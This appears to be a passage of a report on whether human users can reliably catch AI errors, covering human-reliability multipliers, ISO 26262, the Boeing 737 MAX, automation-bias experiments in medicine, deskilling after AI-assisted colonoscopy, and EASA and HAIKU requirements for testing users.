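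In the original method, the factor of 17 applies to a situation that is new to the person or occurs only rarely, so even a captain with 20 years of experience could be unfamiliar with a runway outline that suddenly moves to a taxiway. HEART has a separate condition for inexperienced operators, such as newly qualified workers, with a maximum multiplier of 3. For the landing assistant, practice with simulated failures may matter more than seniority.

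SPAR-H comes from the US nuclear industry and distinguishes diagnosis, which includes noticing and deciding, from action. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, document its values. The table applies each condition separately:

| Condition | Error probability in diagnosis | Error probability in action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 0.1% |
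| Low experience or training | 10% (×10) | 0.3% (×3) |
| High experience or training | 0.5% (×0.5) | 0.05% (×0.5) |
| Missing or misleading display | 50% (×50) | 5% (×50) |
| Not enough time | 100% | 100% |

These values imply that inexperience raises the chance of error more in diagnosis than in action, and that experience does little to offset bad system design. Multiplying the factors for a misleading display and high experience gives a 25% chance of an error in diagnosis, far higher than for a novice with a good display. When time is too short, the method assumes that everyone fails.

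These numbers are less well founded than they look in the table. The multipliers for experience come from an older handbook, THERP, specifically its table of how stress affects skilled workers and novices. SPAR-H's developers first used a multiplier of 10 for inexperience in both diagnosis and action, then used expert judgement to reduce the one for action to 3. Boring and Blackman's comparison of the revised method with the handbook lists a factor of 2 beside SPAR-H's factor of 10 for diagnosis.

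Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the conditions may not act independently or multiply one another's effects as the method assumes. They say SPAR-H does not guarantee valid estimates and advise analysts to compare its results with a plant's history and experts' understanding of the work.

HEART's evidence has gaps as well. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers and other sources, but only 180 papers had usable error data, at least ten participants per condition and participants who represented the working population. They judged 32 of HEART's 38 original conditions fit for purpose, though for some of these they had found no new information to challenge the original value. The revised multiplier for having unnecessary extra people in a team rests on three studies. The most recent found that learner drivers failed their test more often when another person was present.

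Williams created HEART, so the review is not fully independent, but Bell and Williams are fairly candid about the method's main weakness. They are confident that the conditions affect performance and that HEART ranks them sensibly, but less sure how large the effects are. Earlier validation studies found that HEART's results broadly correlated with known data. This evidence is a reasonable basis for comparing two designs, but a weak one for claiming that a particular clinic will make at most 15 errors.

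Neither method has a multiplier for an AI that offers a plausible wrong answer, and the normal values may be much too optimistic in that situation. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Under SPAR-H, diagnosis errors are 20 times as likely with low experience as with high experience, but in this experiment they were only about 1.5 times as likely. Rating a mammogram differs from diagnosing a fault in a control room, but a developer who applied SPAR-H's values to an AI that can give plausible wrong answers would overestimate how much protection an expert provides.

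### How ISO 26262 rates drivers' control

Car makers use a simpler estimate of what people can do. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. For each dangerous malfunction, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and how well drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. The last rating is called controllability:

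| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously the company has to develop the system, on a scale from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a malfunction that could kill people in a common driving situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Assuming that drivers are more capable therefore allows the company to do less engineering. If drivers turn out to be less capable than assumed, the car may fail more often than it would have under a stricter level, and drivers will correct fewer of its failures.

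The standard assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the traffic rules. It does not assume any experience with the system that fails, so a driver who has never felt the steering assistance push towards the wrong lane still fits the description.

Engineers often have to choose a class by judgement rather than by measuring the percentages. According to the standard's guidance, a test with 20 drivers can support a C2 rating if all of them succeed. That result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers would succeed, which is below the 90% that defines C2. At the same confidence level, showing 90% would take 29 successes without a failure, and showing 99% would take 299. The guidance notes this limit and that a test for C1 may not be feasible.

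For automated driving, test drivers also need to be doing what real drivers will be doing. Preston and colleagues note that taking over from an automated vehicle can be difficult for a driver who is not actively engaged and has little awareness of the situation. At SAE Level 3, a driver may legitimately be in that position. A test with attentive drivers who have their hands on the wheel would provide little evidence of how well such a driver takes over.

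ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a neural network may misclassify a lorry as sky even when it runs exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, and engineers applying it are also expected to consider whether the people involved could control them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional automation, not AI. The case is relevant because Boeing's safety assessment relied on the assumption that pilots would correct the system when it went wrong. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares that assumption with what the crews faced.

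MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor and stopped these movements altogether.

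Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the forces on the control column, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, including the MAX, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

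Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight, so it classified the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the systems behind MCAS had to meet. As with controllability in cars, assuming a competent user reduced what engineers had to prove about the machine.

Boeing did test the response in an engineering simulator, where pilots experienced a stabiliser movement like the one MCAS would cause. They could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the heavier control forces. But Boeing produced the movement directly and did not simulate the faults that might lead to it, such as a false sensor reading.

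On the real flights, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS and set off several warnings. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts indicated that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening. The simulator pilots had faced only the mistaken MCAS activation, so their success could not show how a crew would cope with the warnings as well.

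Three crews encountered the fault:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches. The captain switched the system back on, the problem returned, and he cut it out again. | The crew flew on with manual trim and landed. |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. | All 189 people on board died. |
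| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement and countered the second, then apparently used the cutout switches. The aircraft stayed out of trim, and shortly before the crash the flight data suggested that the switches were back on. | All 157 people on board died. |

The NTSB, relying on preliminary accident reports, found that none of the three responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, said the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

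The crews of both accident flights had the authority to override MCAS, and they must have noticed the nose dropping, since they repeatedly raised it. They had more trouble recognising which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses, and that the crews lacked tools for identifying the most effective action.

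Boeing had assumed that pilots would not need exceptional skill. Anyone who defends its assessment by saying that better pilots would have coped gives up that assumption. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did cope, but they took some time to find the solution and worked through three checklists. Three flights are far too few to estimate a miss probability, but two crashes cast serious doubt on an argument that depends on almost every crew succeeding.

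The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever their assessments assume an immediate and correct response. It also asked for better methods of checking such assumptions. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought more rigorous methods had probably become available since.

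As well as training, the NTSB recommended that aircraft systems help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts occur together. This help would be available on every flight, even to a crew that had never practised the failure.

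## Testing whether users perform as assumed

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots, but on an easier problem than the crews later faced. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If ten test pilots catch every misplaced runway outline on a quiet morning, the developer still knows little about whether a tired first officer landing in rain would catch them.

The company should recruit participants from the population that the assurance case describes. If the case names "doctors in this clinic" rather than corneal specialists, the sample should include about the same proportion of residents as the clinic does. The developers' own colleagues are easy to recruit but probably know too much about how the system fails. The workload and time limits should also match the real job, because a doctor who has five minutes per photograph may catch errors that they would miss with only one minute.

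The testers plant errors in the AI's output, using the kinds of error the AI really makes. They measure misses and wrongful overrides separately because these are separate terms in the error formula, *m* and *r*. Participants should also do some cases without the AI, or with correct output. Otherwise, the testers cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the AI's influence or from a lack of skill.

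*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, shows why tests of users should include cases where the AI is right. Even in those cases, early-stage residents gave cancers the correct grade on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious a breast image is, only 44% of the time. If a test had included only wrong outputs, evaluators could have attributed all of the residents' mistakes to the AI.

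Tests should split results by user experience, with enough people in each group. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a study of ten residents, five with up to six months' experience of breast imaging and five with more. The researchers treated their comparison of the two groups as exploratory because each was so small.

### How many AI errors a test needs

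In the imaginary clinics described earlier, the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. If the testers plant no errors and watch specialists handle 500 ordinary cases, the AI will be wrong in about ten of them. If the specialists correct all ten errors, the result looks excellent, but specialists who miss one error in five would also correct all ten about 11% of the time.

The calculation is the same as for ISO 26262's driver tests. If a user misses each error with probability *m*, the chance of correcting *n* errors in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The table shows the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%. A perfect score rules out higher values of *m* with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

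| AI errors in the test, all corrected | Highest miss probability not ruled out | Ordinary cases needed to meet that many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |

The assurance case for these clinics assumed that specialists miss 5% of errors, but ten errors in a trial are far too few to support that figure. The overall score would not reveal a problem either, because doctors who accepted all ten wrong outputs could still be right in 98% of the 500 cases.

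The table treats every correction as independent, which overstates the evidence when the same few people supply them all. Suppose five doctors see 12 planted errors each. If results from the same doctor are moderately correlated (0.2), the 60 errors provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. A perfect score would then rule out only miss probabilities above about 15%. Testing more doctors is therefore more informative than showing each doctor more errors.

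Planting errors can also bias the test. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, participants may learn to distrust the AI and catch more errors than they would at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns of a similar effect, in which a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling an image suspicious.

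Wrongful overrides need a different kind of test. The specialists in the imaginary clinics could override no more than about one correct output in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require them to handle about 6,000 correct outputs without wrongly overriding any. No doctor will handle that many in an experiment, so developers will usually have to estimate *r* from records of real work.

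### Experience and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammography experiment is still one of the clearest measurements of misses. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS grade. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the readers would trust the supposed AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, which gave 324 readings with a wrong suggestion.

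Moderately experienced readers gave the wrong grade in 75% of those readings, nearly as often as inexperienced readers. If the specialists in the imaginary clinics missed errors as often as the very experienced readers did (55%), they would miss 109 of the AI's 200 errors each year, not ten.

The figures do not transfer directly to a hospital, because the AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of those 40 mammograms (30%). The study also compared mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so readers might have misgraded some of the 12 without any AI.

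Later experiments also found that experience helps, and some found a larger benefit. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a 2025 study in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature, such as an artery with an unusual shape, as an aneurysm. The table compares the study's results with those of Dratsch and colleagues and of the Japanese corneal experiment.

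| Experiment | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct grades with right suggestions, then with wrong ones | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Brain scans with false AI findings | Scans rated normal without AI, then with it | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Corneal photographs with false suggestions | Correct diagnoses alone, then with AI | 53.1% → 32.7% | 60.3% → 53.2% |

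The most experienced group lost less accuracy in all three experiments, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Among the mammogram readers, the most experienced had about a third fewer misses than the least experienced. The most experienced brain-scan readers seem to have lost no accuracy, but that result comes from only 30 readings. They rated 19 scans normal each time, though not necessarily the same 19.

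The kind of experience probably matters as well as the amount. In the breast-imaging simulation, wrong AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, but it did not reduce the accuracy of advanced residents, who had completed dedicated training in breast imaging. The advanced residents chose the right management for cancers slightly more often when the AI was wrong (96% against 88%), though this could easily be chance. Training on the particular kind of image may therefore protect people from AI errors long before they become senior. But no researcher assigned experience at random, and doctors who choose a specialty may have been better at it from the start.

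*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A novice with an easy way to check the output could therefore do better than an expert without one.

The dermatology study, in which primary care physicians' accuracy held steady under wrong advice, is harder to reconcile with the mammogram results. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts judge an AI's explanation against what they already know, while novices treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Neighbouring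 grades on the BI-RADS scale can be hard to separate, so even an expert may see little reason to insist on one over another.

### Physicians with AI training

The trial in Pakistan, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course, was closer to a realistic test in some respects. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could use their normal reference sources or ignore the chatbot. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which physicians had received planted errors.

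*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how often the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, in addition to the reasoning-quality scores given earlier. It was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors and 90.5% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

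These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the misled group did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, it must have got about 62% of the faulty ones right, a miss probability of about 38%. This is close to the 40% invented for generalists in the imaginary clinics. The estimate assumes that the faulty and sound cases were equally difficult.

This trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether a course on AI would bring untrained users up to the assumed standard. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial, with 72 physicians and six cases, that evaluated a nudge meant to help physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the AI's advice. All 72 had AI training, so this later trial cannot isolate the effect of training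 either.

Some evidence supports training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. But the larger benefit could come from making better use of correct advice rather than from catching more errors. To learn whether training helps users catch errors, researchers would have to train a random half of the participants, plant errors in the AI advice given to all of them, and count both the errors they miss and the correct advice they reject.

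*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that could become a randomised experiment. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised with a chatbot in a web application. If only a randomly chosen half of the students heard the lecture before the exercise, the researchers could measure the lecture's effect.

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases. The copilot study instead simulated spoken consultations, in which the AI made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient, and its write-up discusses a sign of overreliance. Live advice can arrive before a physician has formed an opinion, and people in the dermatology study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. Trials in which physicians read a complete case before asking for advice may therefore give results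 that are too optimistic for live tools.

### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measurements of how people, AI systems and the two together performed. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

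The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI tended to improve on their performance, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. This fits the error formula, since a person helps only if they correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. Expertise is also relevant, because a specialist is more likely than a novice to outperform the AI. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so fewer people may now outperform it.

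A trial shows the same problem with a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians presumably failed to ask for some good advice and disregarded some they received. A company that looked only for misses would not have noticed this.

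*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a newer reanalysis of the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis, offers the more hopeful explanation that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Studies that told participants the outcomes of their decisions had somewhat better results. When participants got this feedback, AI explanations were associated with better performance than the human or the AI achieved alone. Without it, explanations were associated with worse performance.

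The researchers call the finding tentative because the studies also differed in other ways, and they want experiments that vary the feedback directly. It still suggests that test participants should get the same feedback that users get at work. A pilot who distrusts a runway outline usually sees the real runway within a minute, but a radiologist may never learn that a scan was misread. Giving radiologists the right answer after every test case would make the AI look safer than it is, and never showing pilots the real runway could make it look less safe.

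A developer can't use any of these averages as a miss probability, because they combine different people, tasks and AI systems, and mostly measure overall performance. They can help the developer decide what to test, but it still has to test its own system with its own users.

### EASA's objectives for teamwork

HF-26, one of 34 human factors objectives in EASA's March 2024 guidance, concerns errors that poor design leads users to make. Among other measures, it calls for rigorous testing with as broad a range of expected users as possible. A company that listed both captains and first officers as expected users under CO-01 would fall short if it tested only captains.

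Objective HF-27 covers errors in what EASA calls human-AI resource management. The name comes from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to communicate and use all available people, equipment and procedures. EASA lists six kinds of error. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how to provoke them in a simulator, using the version of the landing assistant that can take over speed control from the pilot.

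| Error | A way to provoke it |
|---|---|
| The user does not follow the division of tasks | Pass speed control to the assistant during a radio call and see whether the pilot still moves the throttles. |
| Teamwork breaks down | Give several false warnings, then a true one. |
| A cross-check is incomplete or incorrect | Outline a taxiway and record whether the pilot consults the landing instruments. |
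| The user and system misunderstand each other | Have the pilot give an instruction with two possible meanings. |
| They have different pictures of the situation | Pause the simulator and compare the pilot's answers with the assistant's data. |
| Authority to decide is unclear | Have the assistant argue for landing when the pilot wants to climb away. |

For the fifth error, EASA explicitly asks for user trials. The applicant must demonstrate that the system's representation of the situation reflects the end user's situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. This applies at both Level 2A and Level 2B, even though the user and system need not share an understanding at 2A. EASA does not specify a method, a number of participants or a pass mark. One common way to measure situation awareness is to pause a simulation without warning, blank the displays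 and ask the pilot questions.

Testers should compare both the pilot's answers and the assistant's data with the true situation, because the pilot and the assistant can agree and both be wrong. For example, the assistant may outline a taxiway as the runway, and the pilot may believe it. The safety argument depends on the pilot recognising the taxiway and disagreeing with the assistant, so testers should count the cases in which the pilot is right and the assistant is wrong.

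EASA's advice on cross-checking is easier to turn into a pass mark. If an AI system replaces one of two people, the revised procedures should be at least as effective as the two-person ones. A company could give the same planted errors to two-pilot crews and to single pilots using the AI, then compare how many each arrangement leaves uncorrected.

EASA expects user errors to change with the AI level. It thinks users will act on wrong output more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then to 2B. They may also leave a task undone because they believe the AI is doing it, or approve something by accident because they have so much to approve. Good user performance with a version that only recommends is therefore weak evidence that users will perform well with a version that also acts.

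### The HAIKU requirements

HAIKU, a European research project, wrote a longer list of human factors requirements for aviation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes 165 of them, 51 of which are also in EASA's guidance. The requirements cover eight areas: design around the user, roles and responsibilities, making sense of the situation, communication, teamwork, errors and failures, competence and training, and the organisation's readiness.

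The project applied the list to three prototypes:

- **A startle assistant** helps a single pilot after a sudden event. Surprise can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, and the assistant directs attention to the instruments that matter.
- **A rerouting assistant** helps a flight crew choose another airport when weather or a closure rules out the planned one. The crew can accept its suggestion, examine the reasons or find their own solution.
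- **A control tower assistant** carries out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them. The controller steps in when something unusual happens, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway.

Licensed pilots and air traffic controllers took part in simulations of the prototypes. The design teams worked through the requirements, typically spending a full day on them. For the startle assistant, this review raised 27 issues for the team to consider, including how the display shows whether the assistant is on and whether its guidance might interfere with other alerts. The team could then examine some of these issues in a second round of simulations.

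The teams found the process useful, and finding 27 issues is a good result for a day's work. But this kind of review identifies questions about the user's performance without measuring it. A team could answer every question sensibly and still not know how many wrong airport suggestions a crew would accept.

The questions on competence were also the hardest to answer. The list has nine requirements on new competences and nine on training needs, but many made no sense for such early prototypes. Pilots and controllers who took part in the simulations said they would want specialised training. The HAIKU paper places work on competence and training late in development, once the design is stable. A company that waits until then to define its expected user may find that the design needs a more skilled person than any airline can supply. It is better to write a provisional description early and revise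 it after each round of tests.

### Volunteers and workers on a routine shift

Experiments may underestimate the miss probability. Participants know that somebody is watching them, and they work for an hour or two. They may also have volunteered because AI interests them, and they may guess that some of the AI's outputs are wrong. A radiologist near the end of a long shift, using software that has been right all week, could be much less alert.

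If people try harder in a study than at work, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. A group that misses half of the planted errors while trying hard is unlikely to do better when bored, but a group that catches nearly all of them might do much worse. But experiments can also make people perform worse than usual, because wrong answers harm nobody, the software is unfamiliar, and a written case gives the doctor no patient to question. A developer therefore needs evidence from real work, whatever the result.

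One source of such evidence is EASA's Objective HF-28, under which the system should log users' errors, keep the logs after a shutdown, and let developers look for common patterns. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. But a log that relies on the AI's own judgement can be misleading. If the landing assistant mistakes a taxiway for the runway, it could record the pilot's correct decision to climb away as an error. The log should store what the system proposed, what the user did and when, and somebody should later add what the situation actually was.

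Checking whether the outputs that users accepted were correct is expensive. In a year, the specialists in the imaginary clinics correct 190 of the AI's errors and accept ten, along with 9,800 correct outputs. Suppose another specialist re-examines 1,000 randomly chosen accepted cases without seeing the AI's suggestions. This audit would find about one missed error, which is compatible with anything from almost no misses to about 55 in the year. Adding 55 misses to the 190 corrected errors gives 245 AI errors, so the miss probability could be as high as 22% (55 out of 245). If generalists had handled all the cases, the audit would typically find eight missed errors. The clinics could therefore use the audit to detect a serious problem, but not to confirm that the miss probability was 5%.

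Laboratory results can provide many more checks at little extra cost. But doctors may order fewer tests when they feel sure of a diagnosis, so the results could leave out many of the cases in which a doctor confidently accepted a wrong suggestion.

Field data are much better for measuring wrongful overrides. The clinics see 9,800 correct outputs a year, well above the 6,000 needed for the test described earlier. They only have to review the cases in which a doctor overrode the AI, of which there are a few hundred at most.

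Some workplaces can plant errors during routine shifts. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was not real. A hospital could similarly plant a few old photographs whose diagnosis it knows, provided that no planted result could reach a patient's record. Knowing that planted cases existed might keep the doctors more alert, but the hospital could continue planting them for as long as it used the software.

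An airline cannot show pilots a misplaced runway outline on a real approach to test them. It could add unannounced failures to the simulator sessions they already attend, though pilots expect trouble there. The HAIKU paper suggests running simulations for months instead of days or weeks, to show how people's habits change as they get used to an AI system. Such studies would be expensive, but the paper points out that when airliners changed from dials to computer screens, the industry learned about some of the new problems from a series of accidents.

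## How actual users come to differ from assumed users

Test results apply to the people tested, with the training and habits they had at the time. A company may rely on those results for years. In the meantime the employer can hire different people, and the original users can change, partly because of the AI. Mismatches between actual and assumed users commonly arise in five ways, none of which requires a change to the assurance case: more people get access, training gets worse, skills fade, users start approving the AI's output routinely, or an update changes the software.

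### Wider access and weaker training

Systems often spread to new settings because they work. A hospital that likes its corneal classifier may install it in the emergency department, where the doctor on duty at night is rarely a corneal specialist. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, warn that people can easily use highly autonomous AI systems beyond their intended scope, where significant failures can occur. They want analysts to ask whether users intend to use each output as the designer intended. A night doctor might treat the classifier's answer as the diagnosis, although its developer meant it as a second opinion for a specialist.

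The first sign of a change in users is usually in the login records, which the hospital can compare with the users named in the assurance case. Even a small change can matter, since in the imaginary clinics described earlier, the claim failed once generalists handled more than about 7% of the cases. A hundred additional specialists would not weaken the claim, but two generalists on a busy night shift might, so the total number of users is a poor guide.

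Training can get worse even though pilots still receive the same certificate. Suppose the landing assistant has 12 equally common kinds of failure, and the original course includes one of each. Pilots miss 5% of the kinds they have practised and 40% of the others. If the airline saves simulator time by cutting the course to four kinds, the average chance of missing a failure rises from 5% to about 28%. The records still show that every pilot passed the course, so to detect the change the airline would also have to record which failures each pilot practised.

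A course can also go out of date when the surroundings change. If airports replace their taxiway lights, the same software may start to outline taxiways it used to ignore, and pilots who trained with the old lights will not expect this. An early sign would be pilots reporting errors that the course's exercises don't cover.

### Skills that fade with disuse

In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automation can increase the need for training. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then spends most of the time watching the machine and no longer practises the skills that manual work maintained. When the machine reaches its limits, the operator has to take over, often in an abnormal situation that demands more skill than ordinary work. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training,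 because their operators get the least practice. Employers will also find the cost of training hardest to justify for these systems.

A study of colonoscopy provides some evidence of such an effect in doctors who use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and a randomised trial then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months or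 so after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average about 28 years of experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would have credited the AI with a gain of about three points, although the rate with AI was about three points lower than the rate before its introduction. This three-point drop could be due to chance.

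Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for the same reason, if doctors in the groups without AI had already grown used to it. Zhou (2025) responds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this claim is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI.

The study has serious limits. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths, and Zhou considers this an important gap. The later group of patients also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was slightly younger, which has the opposite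 effect. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation, and its search found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills.

Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, and some of that decline may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

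A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
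|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

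The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is closer to what most safety arguments have to cover, because an AI system is likely to fail during months of routine use. For example, a pilot whose AI assistant switches off during an approach has no time to regain any lost skill.

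*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre for three years. Their performance without AI did not decline, and those who started with high detection rates improved. But the research team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the current studies inconsistent, which seems fair.

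A developer therefore cannot look up how fast users' skills fade. Besides testing users with planted errors, it can require them to work regularly without the AI and measure how well they do.

### From joint work to routine approval

Users can keep their skills and still start to work differently. After months of good recommendations from a landing assistant, a pilot who used to judge the approach before looking at the recommendation may start to look at the recommendation first. A heavy workload encourages this because approving is quicker than thinking the problem through. If the developer tested pilots who formed their own view first, the results no longer describe how these pilots work. Signs of the change include less time spent on each recommendation and long runs of approvals.

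The same weakness in a system can lead users to react in opposite ways. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly, but the air traffic controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. After this happens repeatedly, one controller may ignore the AI, which they call disuse, and another may accept its recommendations without understanding them, which they class as misuse. In the error formula, misuse raises the miss probability *m*, while disuse can raise *r*, the rate at which users override correct outputs. Supervisors should look at each controller's acceptance rate, since an average across controllers could hide the difference between those who accept everything and those who accept nothing.

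Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". Taken literally, this objective would exclude almost any useful assistant, because even experts sometimes follow bad advice. A company could more realistically commit to measuring overreliance and keeping it below a stated limit.

### The competence shadow

Safety engineers also use AI to find the hazards that an assurance case has to address. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI draft can narrow the thinking of the engineers who review it. Siddique gives the example of a company building a robot to care for elderly people at home. An AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit the ways in which a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. Engineers who start from that list may check every item carefully without thinking of dementia.

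The theory has four mechanisms. Each value in the table is the share of a reviewer's ability that remains after that mechanism has had its effect.

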